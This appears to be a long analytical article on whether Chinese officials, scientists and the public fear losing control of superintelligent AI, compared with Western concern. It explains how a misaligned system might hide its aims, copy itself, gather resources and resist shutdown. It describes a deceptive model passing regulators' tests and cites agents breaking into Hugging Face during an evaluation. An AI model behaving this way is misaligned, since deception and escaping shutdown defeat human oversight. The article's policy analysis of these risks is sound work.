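# Chinese elite and public attitudes toward losing control of superintelligent AI, compared with Western concern

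## What losing control of AI means, and how Chinese opinion can be known

Loss of control of AI means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Since 2023, many of the best-known AI scientists in North America and Britain have publicly warned that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Researchers disagree about whether people in China share this worry. Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that it was his "suspicion" that no parallel conversation was happening there. The newsletter Logogram, in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, called such an assumption "quite silly". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, saw "mounting evidence" that China does share the concern. The China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, responded to Sheehan by urging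 caution about the idea that Chinese and Western views are converging.

Much of this disagreement is about what the terms mean and how much anyone can infer from public statements in a country where some opinions are risky to voice.

### The fear, step by step

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, 通用人工智能), AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence (超级智能) would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. AI research is itself intellectual work, so a good enough system could help build a better one, which could then do the same. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the very rapid gain in capability that might follow is called an intelligence explosion (智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take more loosely as a burst of progress).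 In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a major AI lab, coauthored a paper on this possibility. Gao and his coauthors wrote, as Sheehan reports, that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures.

Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, so it may learn goals they did not intend. They cannot yet read its goals from those numbers with much confidence. In a weak system this is a nuisance, because somebody notices the bad behaviour and retrains the model.

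Developers can't retrain an AI system that is able to stop them. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off or changes the goal, so a system that plans better than its makers might hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere or gather resources before they notice. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the developer can't recall the copies even when the model is harmless. None of this requires malice or feelings. Chinese scientists often describe the danger as machine "consciousness", which can sound like science fiction. Logogram examined how Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua University, uses "subjective consciousness" (主观意识), and concluded that he probably means long-term goals, awareness of one's own situation and strategic planning. Western researchers worry about similar properties.

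Someone can accept the whole chain and still not worry about it. Three years after his paper, Gao himself described AGI as a distant possibility. Losing control also need not mean extinction. Existential risk means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and a runaway system that did great harm before people shut it down would cause neither.

### Other fears that travel with it

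Speeches and surveys tend to group different dangers together as "AI risks." A rough way to separate them is to ask who could still stop the harm as it happens. In a loss of control, nobody could. By contrast, a firm that replaces its clerks with software could stop, and so could a fraudster who clones a voice. When a foreign power dominates the AI market and squeezes everyone else, the harm comes from AI that someone does control.

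Fear of AI can cover many different worries. In one article, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, two Chinese scholars of AI and national security, worried about ChatGPT's influence on public opinion, leaks of government data, military uses, crime, mass unemployment and American hegemony. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, summarises the article without mentioning loss of control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long warning about AI in September 2026. According to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he was concerned about adversaries who use AI to threaten "political security, institutional security and ideological security", along with foreign spies and countries that use an AI lead to impose technology controls. His fear of AI is serious but mostly about misuse and rivalry, so "Beijing fears AI"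 would be a misleading summary for readers interested in loss of control.

Censorship failures are harder to separate from loss of control, because a chatbot that produces forbidden sentences has in a small way escaped its developer's control. The China Media Project described standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" come at the top of the 31 risks that the questions cover, and one set of sample questions tests whether a model treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. But a developer whose model fails can still retrain or withdraw it, and the fear of losing control of AI is about losing that power.

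### Words that mislead in translation

失控 (*shīkòng*) is the usual Chinese term for "loss of control", and it can also mean social or political disorder. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on how they define control. Zhang Bo, discussing the difficulty of steering neural networks, told a 2022 conference that people had expected to lose control of robots only once machines neared human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control" of rudimentary ones. Chinese guidelines of May 2026 on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *How China Is Tackling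 The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. Neither use has much to do with superintelligence, but the AI Safety Governance Framework does include a scenario in which AI seeks power for itself. Two bodies issued this guidance document under the CAC's direction in September 2024, and the CAC expanded it a year later.

可控 (*kěkòng*), "controllable", is even easier to misread. Party leaders have for years called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judged from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's July 2026 forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, gives political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology as possible meanings. An English reader may therefore take "controllable AI" to mean AI that humans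 can shut down when it may refer to AI from domestic suppliers. The phrase 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control", in the headline of 华龙网's *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026), is harder to read as a reference to suppliers because it specifies that humans are in control. Even here, Arcesati sees the Party leaning towards a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgment and power.

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies or political threats). *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), the official English text of Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, has "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" The newsletter Sinocism's version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), has "how is safety to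 be guaranteed?" The Chinese, 安全如何保障, supports either translation, so whether an English reader thinks of hackers or malfunctions depends on which version they read.

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mislead, though less seriously. 通用 means both "general" and "general-purpose", and Chinese writers have used the term for AI that is merely versatile. Academic usage can be stricter. Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, an article on whether AI develops continuously, describes the familiar progression from narrow AI to general intelligence to superintelligence, then argues that it is not continuous.

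### Who speaks, and with what authority

"China" here means at least five groups. Party and state leaders set overall policy, and regulators such as the CAC turn it into rules. Scientists and policy advisers matter more than their American counterparts. Sheehan notes that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and Gao Wen has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Company leaders are less eager or less able to shape public debate than American executives are. Evidence of public opinion comes mainly from surveys and online comments. The groups overlap, so one person's remarks can belong to two of them. Zhang Bo, for example, is a professor and also chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards.

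Their statements do not all carry equal authority. The analysts Alice Miller and Michael Swaine rank the authority of Chinese sources by the issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). Applied to AI, their rule gives roughly this order.

1. A top leader's speech, or a decision of the Party leadership. Xi's Shanghai speech belongs here, and so does the July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of top Party leaders, with its call for AI safety oversight.
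2. Editorials and commentaries in the Party's own organs, above all the newspaper *People's Daily*, which CSIS, an American think tank, describes as the Party's official mouthpiece, and the theory journal *Qiushi*. Some carry pen names that stand for an institution: "Guo Ping", for example, represents the CAC, as The Diplomat (2017) explains. Wen Ping (2026), in *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"), is a *Qiushi* commentary under a pen name, from two days before Xi's speech.
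3. A minister's article or a ministry's guidance. Chen Yixin's warning is one. The governance framework sits at about this level too, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that it is not binding.
4. An expert's commentary on an official website, such as the interpretation of the framework that the CAC published, with its talk of AI "breaking loose".
5. A professor's talk or a company head's interview, which commits nobody except the speaker.

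Sources on the second rung are less authoritative than they look. Swaine later described one well-known *People's Daily* pen name as at best a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. *Global Times*, a tabloid that foreign reporters often quote, is a commercial publication, and Miller considers nothing in it authoritative in any meaningful sense.

Restrictions on official media also vary by medium. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, the political scientist Clyde Yicheng Wang quotes an official media employee who put the restrictions on the print newspaper at "level 9 or 10" and those on its social media at 4 or 5. Print editors want a precedent for every line, ideally a leader's published words. Readers therefore learn little from stock phrases and rather more from new ones. "Always under human control" first appeared in September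 2021 in a document from the science ministry's expert committee on AI. Xi adopted it in October 2023, so it was old by July 2026. His call in Shanghai for monitoring, early warning and emergency response was also old, since the newsletter AI Safety in China had reported the same list from an earlier summary of his remarks. His promise to "forestall loss of control" (失控) was new, since Arcesati knows of no earlier case in which he used the term about AI specifically.

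This kind of reading can go too far. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted the phrase "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", from a speech of 8 July, as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That may be right, but the words "increasingly apparent" are weak evidence for it.

### Reading people who cannot speak freely

A statement's rank shows how far it commits the Party, but not whether anyone believes it. The professor's talk, though lowest in rank, may be better evidence of belief.

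Logogram argues that prudent people in China avoid contradicting the Party's guidelines, and that a prominent person will sometimes repeat a message on instruction. Where the top leadership has not settled on a view, though, experts have considerable room to comment on their own field, and what they choose to raise gives some indication of what they think. If that is right, timing matters a great deal. Huang Tiejun, who later led the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, when no official line required it. That is much stronger evidence of personal opinion than a professor's first call to prevent loss of control a week after Xi mentions it. Silence is weak evidence in either direction, because some subjects are off limits. For example, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes Chinese summaries of Western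 safety essays that conveyed the urgency and often left out Party control and rivalry with the United States.

Much of the Chinese record is unlikely to be a show for foreigners, meant to make China look responsible or to coax rivals into slowing down. Most of the statements that Logogram collected are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English, so they would be a very poor way to influence foreigners. This reasoning doesn't apply to joint declarations with foreign scientists, or to a speech like Xi's, which he gave before foreign guests and which state media published in English the same day.

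Some of this talk about AI safety is probably performance. Logogram thinks it plausible that certain experts talk about safety to place themselves in a global class of farsighted technologists, especially if their engagement with the subject is new and thin. Governments have similar motives. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit in 2023, and Sheehan observes that signing also kept China a place in international discussions of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders have more reason to show foreigners that they share such concerns now that Chinese models are nearing the frontier. The China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* goes further and lists "international signaling on AI safety" as part of China's AI strategy.

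Spending is a useful check on whether stated concern is sincere, because it is harder to fake than a speech. Zhou Bowen began speaking publicly about AI safety fairly recently, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he directs, supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China. Huang has voiced concern for far longer, but his academy has not produced much safety research. It is therefore hard to classify either man as simply sincere or performing.

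Surveys of ordinary people can be distorted by preference falsification, which is when people state views they do not hold because their true views may be risky to express. The direction of the distortion is not obvious, because official language now endorses both enthusiasm for AI and human control over it. Many polls also do not measure attitudes toward losing control of AI. The Chinese optimism that the magazine Asterisk discusses comes partly from a question about whether AI does more good than harm, and a person who dreads superintelligence could still answer yes.

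### The Western yardstick

Western opinion is divided. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. At least three researchers at Chinese institutions also signed: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The Los Angeles Times (2023) noted that Elon Musk and others had called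 for a pause in AI development two months earlier, and raised the question of whether the new warning was a marketing ploy. Others in Western policy circles regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from the harm AI already does. The argument was still unsettled in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI's capabilities were outpacing its safeguards. According to Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, President Trump replied to such warnings that the only control AI needs is a strong and intelligent president.

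## What Party and government documents say about AI escaping control

In 2018, official Chinese documents on AI used a stock phrase about dependable national technology. By 2026, the Party's theory journal had warned that AI might threaten human survival. For most of that period, the most authoritative texts were the vaguest about AI escaping control, while the explicit descriptions appeared in non-binding guidance and expert commentary.

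### The older formula and what it asked for

In October 2018, Xi Jinping chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI and called for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), in a sentence that also mentioned the people's interests and national security. That context is one reason to accept the view that leaders meant sovereign control over the technology. Another is that when regulators first turned such language into tests for companies, the tests did not cover systems that resist their operators. The CAC's first two sets of AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required providers to complete "safety/security evaluations". Sheehan explains that these were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights.

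Still, the formula never excluded technical control. The AI of 2018 recognised faces and recommended videos, so an official who wrote "controllable" had little reason to think about machines with plans of their own. Officials could later mean something different by the same word, so the formula is nearly useless for dating a change in their thinking.

The phrase "always under human control" is more informative, though it first appeared in a non-binding 2021 document from the science ministry, which Sheehan doubted represented the leadership's views. Xi later used the phrase in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for international governance. That gave it his authority but imposed no duty on any Chinese developer.

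### One clause from the Third Plenum

The Third Plenum, held about once every five years, sets economic and social policy. Its July 2024 decision has one clause on AI safety, 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The Party's official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Both translate 安全 as "safety", but it can also mean "security".

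A decision of this rank instructs the whole Party and state apparatus, so ministries had to act on AI oversight, but not on loss of control in particular, because the clause doesn't mention it.

Sheehan inferred the leaders' meaning from the surrounding text. The clause is in a long section on national security, in a subsection on "public security governance" that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety. It comes right after a call for stronger cybersecurity. The leaders covered AI-generated content briefly in a separate section, so Sheehan ruled out censorship as the subject and concluded that they meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

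This argument is good on the size of the harm but weaker on its cause. Hackers who used AI to shut down a power grid would also threaten public safety on a large scale, and the nearby words on cybersecurity fit such hackers at least as well as a runaway system.

Official commentary in the following weeks left the Party's position unclear. The explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". An op-ed in *People's Daily* was much closer to Western safety concerns and called for "frontier safety technology" and safe, controllable large general-purpose models. Both were published with official approval, so neither alone gives an accurate picture of the Party's position.

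### The scenario in the governance framework

Less than two months later, in September 2024, the first AI Safety Governance Framework included an explicit loss-of-control scenario, China's first according to the Reuters report on NDTV. The framework said it could not rule out that AI would one day obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek external power. Such an AI might then compete with humans for control.

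Most of this closely matches the Western argument. The exception is self-awareness, which that argument does not require. Its inclusion suggests that the drafters combined a technical argument with an older idea of machines becoming conscious.

Loss of control takes up very little of this non-binding guidance. The framework lists it last of three ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The ethical risks themselves come after longer passages on flawed models, data leaks, cyberattacks and misuse.

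The CAC released the expanded version in September 2025 with two relevant changes. The first is that its scenario now says AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources, replicates and seeks power. The 2024 version didn't indicate how fast the danger might arrive, so a reader could imagine regulators watching it grow over years. A sudden leap would leave much less time to notice bad behaviour and retrain the model. The new scenario resembles an intelligence explosion, though the document doesn't describe the feedback loop of AI research that might cause the leap.

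The other change was a new governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). A principle ranks above an entry in a list because it is supposed to guide how officials treat every risk in the document. But it is also vaguer, because 失控 has several meanings, and the pairing with "trusted application" gives some support to reading it as only a call for AI products to work as their makers promise.

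The expert interpretation on the CAC's website gives the principle the stronger reading, as a guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development. Its language is the gravest in the framework texts. It also has the least authority of them, although the CAC's decision to publish it gives it some weight.

### What Xi has said

Xi chaired a second Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to the official summary, he told the members that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for faster work on laws and ethical standards, and for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Most of the summary was about self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, and about using AI in industry.

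The list of systems is more informative than the old formula at the end of it. The Third Plenum decision also used the phrase "monitoring, early warning" to describe what China needs for biosafety. Xi was placing AI among the serious hazards that the state handles with sensors, alarms and emergency crews. In the summary, he did not specify what kind of accident he had in mind.

Remarks to the Politburo direct the ministries without creating rules that a company could violate, and officials can choose which parts to repeat. Yu Xiaohui heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. His *Qiushi* article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), opens by recalling both of Xi's study sessions. It cites them for Xi's view of AI as a major driver of industrial change, and for the strategic question of whether China can seize the opportunity. The opening does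 not mention risk, so a year after the second session, it presented that session to Party readers as a speech about getting ahead.

The emphasis shifted in the summer of 2026. At a June press conference, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the state planning agency, paraphrased Xi's message on AI. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates part of it as a pledge to "manage and control risks, strengthen prevention efforts" and explore cooperation on oversight. Irene Zhang, one of the newsletter's writers, saw "keen prevention rhetoric" in this and counted it among the signs that the leadership is genuinely concerned. But Zhou's phrase for the danger was "AI safety risks" (人工智能安全风险), which could refer to almost any of the fears described that way.

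On 8 July, Xi gave the "double-edged sword" speech to China's scientific establishment, at a joint meeting of its academies and its national award ceremony. Wen Ping quotes him as wanting officials to "closely track" new technologies and promote science that is "safe and controllable" (安全可控). On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that AI must "always remain under human control".

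The difference in audiences makes the Shanghai speech weaker evidence of Xi's private fears. He used the ambiguous old wording with Chinese scientists and saved the clearer wording, which foreigners are most likely to understand as concern about runaway AI, for a conference with foreign guests. Two speeches are a small sample, and the phrase "always under human control" first appeared in a Chinese document for Chinese readers. But the pattern fits the suspicion of ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, that the Shanghai speech might be a "barbarian handling exercise". He compared it with Xi's 2017 speech to the World Economic Forum, which presented China as a counterweight to American tariffs. China later used economic coercion against South Korea, Japan and Australia when security disputes arose.

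Schneider's comparison with free trade shows that Xi drops a reassuring promise when it conflicts with state power. It is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because Xi would have less reason to drop a promise that protects China too, as keeping AI under human control does, than a promise of free trade, which restrains China for the benefit of others.

Translations of the Shanghai speech differ on whether Xi mentioned "loss of control", a phrase that Arcesati considered new for him. Xi spoke of "endogenous and derivative risks", meaning roughly those that arise inside the technology and those that follow from its spread through society. In ChinaTalk's translation, he then asks the audience to "prevent misuse and abuse", which refers to harmful use by people. "Loss of control" does not appear in that version, so only the sentence about human control addresses the issue. In either version,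 the passage is a small part of a speech that also promoted openness, and it places no legal duty on anyone. Its main effect inside China is probably to give ministries and editors a sentence from Xi that they can safely build on.

### *Qiushi* on human survival

Wen Ping's July commentary on keeping technology a tool makes a useful baseline for what *Qiushi* published four months later.

Wen Ping worries a lot about control, but in a Marxist and humanist way. He fears that people may give up independent judgment and obey the algorithm's output, and that their labour may shrink to labelling data. He sees a "deeper danger" when AI decides how society distributes information, resources and opportunity while ordinary people can neither understand nor question it. Some Western researchers similarly worry that humans could gradually lose influence without any machine rebellion. But Wen Ping never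 suggests that the AI might want something. He holds that AI is in essence "materialized labor and an extension of human intellect", however complex the model. He blames the opposite belief on Western instrumental rationalism. He recommends ethics reviews, corporate accountability, better laws and public education.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* carried an article about an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发). *Trump on superintelligence*, by Jacques Thibodeau (posting as jacquesthibs, 2026), summarises the article's warning that such an event could lead AI to develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Wen Ping's July article in the journal had described AI as a tool, which has no goals of its own. The two articles can be reconciled if July's describes what AI ought to remain and November's warns of what it might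 become. Even so, the danger described had shifted from how society uses AI to the goals AI might develop.

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Others may read the article as the journal's own view that doesn't reflect a change in policy. Both could be right, because strong language in *Qiushi* doesn't necessarily commit the leadership to anything. *Qiushi* is the Central Committee's journal, but it also publishes technocrats such as Yu and pseudonymous commentators, whose articles don't bind ministries the way a Central Committee decision does.

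According to jacquesthibs, the article doesn't call for slowing down. An author who thought human survival was at stake in the next few years, and who was allowed to say so, might be expected to ask for some delay. The omission could mean that the author thinks safeguards will be enough, or that the author was allowed to describe the danger but not to propose a delay.

Early in the year, the Party's central newspaper, People's Daily (2026), interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about superintelligence. Zeng argued that it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to chase quick results and lead humanity into a danger from which it could not recover (万劫不复). The interviewer, staff commentator Peng Fei, used the term 失控 ("loss of control") for superintelligence in one of his questions and said its effects would cross borders. He also accused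 some developed countries of pressing the accelerator to the floor. China Daily published the interview in English on 12 February under the headline "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026).

An interview gives the scientist's position, not the newspaper's, so this doesn't refute Sheehan's claim about *Qiushi*. It does make the November article look less like a sudden break, because editors at the Party's main newspaper had thought the subject fit to print nine months earlier. One reason they were comfortable with it is that the people Peng's question portrays as reckless are foreign.

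The first two official voices to discuss AI at any length after the *Qiushi* article did not repeat its message, which suggests that it had not announced a new Party line. One was Fu Xiaoqiang, president of a think tank with links to the Chinese secret services, who wrote a front-page article ten days later in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), Fu complained that institutions were not keeping up with technology and told officials to prepare for the worst. The AI dangers he listed were deepfakes, cognitive manipulation and biased algorithms. He wanted a national network, run by AI, to detect security threats in real time.

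*Global Times* was more dismissive. A New York Times opinion article on 23 November had predicted that China would soon panic about AI and restrain its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* replied that the panic was American and that discussion in China was "notably more clear-eyed". It ended with the old formula of "secure and controllable" AI. Global Times would probably mock a prediction of Chinese panic whatever the leadership thought. Fu's article is better evidence of the leadership's views because of where it appeared. But ten days is little time for an article to echo *Qiushi*, and Fu may have written most of his before *Qiushi* came out.

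### From a scenario on paper to a fear in the leadership

The 2024 framework alone is very weak evidence of how much China's leaders worry about losing control of AI. Its purpose was to list the risks of AI, and a risk that "cannot be ruled out" need not be considered likely. By then China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and scientists who took loss of control seriously were advising the government, so a list without it would have looked incomplete.

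The revisions are harder to explain this way, because drafters who had included the scenario only for completeness could have left it alone in 2025. Instead they made it more alarming and wrote a principle about it. The regulator also published a commentary on human survival, and within a year Xi used the word 失控 about AI in a prepared speech. Each step was deliberate, and the later ones came from higher up. So it is reasonable to believe that people with influence in Beijing consider loss of control a real possibility, and that by mid-2026 Xi was at least willing to endorse the concern publicly.

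Considerable evidence suggests that losing control of AI is not the leadership's greatest worry. Sheehan judged in 2024 that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. He cited a Party saying that advisers like to repeat, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Chen Yixin issued his warning about political security two months after Shanghai, when a minister had strong encouragement to discuss AI escaping control. According to NDTV, he also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to China's critical infrastructure. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, treats China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

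That need can coexist with a fear of runaway AI, because a party that insists on controlling everything would find a machine that nobody can switch off intolerable. Its leaders may find the scenario easier to take seriously than politicians elsewhere do. But the phrase "always under human control" is weak evidence of such a fear, because the Party would use it whether it was thinking of superintelligence or of chatbots that discuss Taiwan.

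The strongest language did not bring an obvious change in behaviour either. In the same week as the Shanghai speech, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, "seemingly without close scrutiny", as a ChinaTalk writer noted. Reuters had reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Such limits would keep the technology in Chinese hands but would not help humans keep control of it.

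This is weak evidence of how much Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, because Western leaders would fail the same test. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction kept building AI. People can be frightened of a technology and still think it worse to let a rival have it first. Party documents also have to present the Party as able to handle every problem, so even a badly frightened leader would probably approve a text about early warning and emergency response.

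A leader with no fear of losing control of AI could have issued the same text. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". Much of what Beijing has written about loss of control reads like an emergency plan for a dam failure, which governments write mainly because they expect to keep running dams.

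## How officials express confidence that AI can be controlled

Chinese officials who warn about AI usually add that the state can manage it. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Party's top leadership body, the Politburo Standing Committee, did both in one answer at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. According to *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), the official English summary from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, he compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not feel safe stepping on the gas without knowing that the brake worked. He said China had "robust regulatory systems, institutions and measures" and was confident that it could manage AI soundly.

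Ding compared AI to a car that needs good brakes so that China can drive it fast. This assumes that the driver can brake, and much of the official case depends on AI being controllable in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton used a different comparison that July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he likened the situation to keeping "a very cute tiger cub as a pet". According to eNCA's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, he said that the owner must be able to train the cub not to kill him when it grows up.

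### A tool that the Party can regulate

The argument that AI can be controlled has four steps, and different people tend to make different ones. The first is that AI is a tool that people made. The second is that its risks fall into types that officials can list. The third is that laws, standards and tests can deal with each type, and the fourth is that the Party has the authority to make everyone comply.

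The Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿) invited three scholars to write about AI in June 2026. One of them, Yang Jianlei, sets out the first step in full in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?", 2026). He describes a large model as a statistical system that compresses a mass of data, extracts the patterns and uses them to predict. He writes that it has no independent consciousness, values or moral responsibility, and he rejects the ideas that AI is a mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful "black box". He also warns that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgment. Wen Ping defined AI in nearly the same words in *Qiushi* a month later, so the definition is probably an approved formula more than one scholar's opinion.

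Yang's description of how models work is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they are safe, because a model can have an unintended goal without being conscious. Calling models tools also does little to show that they are safe, since by Yang's own account machines have evolved from tools that passively carry out orders into agents that perceive and make decisions.

The second step is to compare AI to other technologies that once frightened people. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told AFP that Beijing does not see AI as a "god-in-a-box". In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, he says officials consider it closer to electricity or the automobile, which are hugely useful and "ultimately manageable through regulation". This comparison is sensible for deepfakes or biased hiring software, but societies learned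 to manage cars by changing the rules after many crashes, and changing the rules after an accident that nobody could reverse would be too late.

Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, told United Nations guests in Xi'an on 21 August 2026 that China's rules and ethical principles make sure that AI is "safe, secure and controllable". His examples in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026) included the interim rules on generative AI, the governance framework and the AI legislation now in preparation. He had just repeated Xi's line about human control. He then warned that some models could attack critical infrastructure and said he wanted countries to prevent "abuses and malicious use", but he didn't remark on the difference between losing control of AI and people misusing it.

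In a September 2026 article, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, put "upholding the Party's overall leadership" first among his remedies for the threats posed by AI, according to UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, a Taiwanese report that quotes his Chinese wording. Chen wrote that the Party should manage the internet and data, and so turn the advantages of its leadership into effective AI governance.

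One reason people worry about a race to superintelligence is that no single company can stop without falling behind. Party leadership solves that problem because the government can order every company to stop. But authority over engineers doesn't let anyone read a model's goals, so it helps only once somebody has noticed that something is wrong.

Officials also give a reason to keep developing AI. In a November 2024 *People's Daily* article, *强化科技创新对高质量发展的根本支撑*, science minister Yin Hejun quotes Xi's saying that security is the precondition of development and development the guarantee of security. The threats Yin describes come from foreign governments that cut supply chains and suppress China's high-tech industry. He wants China to keep firm control of the science and technology it depends on. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July 2025 he told foreign ministers in Shanghai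 that technological monopolies and unequal access were major problems with AI. *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies* (Li Menghan, 2025) reports that he told a press conference that October that the government was fostering innovation to speed up AI's development.

Yin's idea of security is close to the older meaning of "controllable", which concerns sovereignty. It also makes caution look dangerous, because if development guarantees security, a country that slows down to be safe becomes less secure.

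Other officials put safety first but justify it as useful for growth. At a conference in November 2025, Lu Wei, vice-chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, called AI security the lifeline of development (Li Jing, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). The *People's Daily* theory article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, published on 1 December 2026, opens by calling safety and controllability an important precondition for AI's high-quality development. It appeared two weeks after *Qiushi* warned about human survival.

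### What the instruments could do about a model that resists

The instruments behind officials' confidence differ a good deal in how much they could do about a model that has picked up an unintended goal, behaves well whenever anyone tests it, and tries to avoid correction afterwards.

**Registration** comes first. A developer must file a model with the CAC, the internet regulator, and meet its standards before it can legally launch the model. The state then knows which developers offer which models, and it can keep a model off the market. But a model can cause trouble before its launch. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation, when there was no product to register. Registration would also fail to stop a model that misbehaves only after launch.

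**Security assessments** are the tests a developer must pass to register. Besides the bank of questions, they cover how the developer filters and labels training data, according to the China Media Project. Our imaginary model would pass easily by giving the approved answers. But the assessments show that the CAC can make a whole industry run laborious tests before every launch, and that companies can staff them. Regulators could add questions about deception or a trial of the off switch without building a new bureaucracy. They would still need a test that a deceptive model couldn't recognise, and nobody has one that is known to work.

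Technical standards can spread a good method once someone has found it. According to Reuters, they also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and envisage independent researchers auditing open models. Developers may choose not to commission these assessments.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state institute with an important part in evaluating AI and drafting standards, acknowledges that there is little to standardise so far. In its January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT says that defences for AI are still exploratory, that testing is getting harder and that traditional management mechanisms fit AI poorly. It had some reason to stress these gaps, because it was explaining why industry needed its new framework. Even so, its assessment falls well short of confidence that AI can already be controlled.

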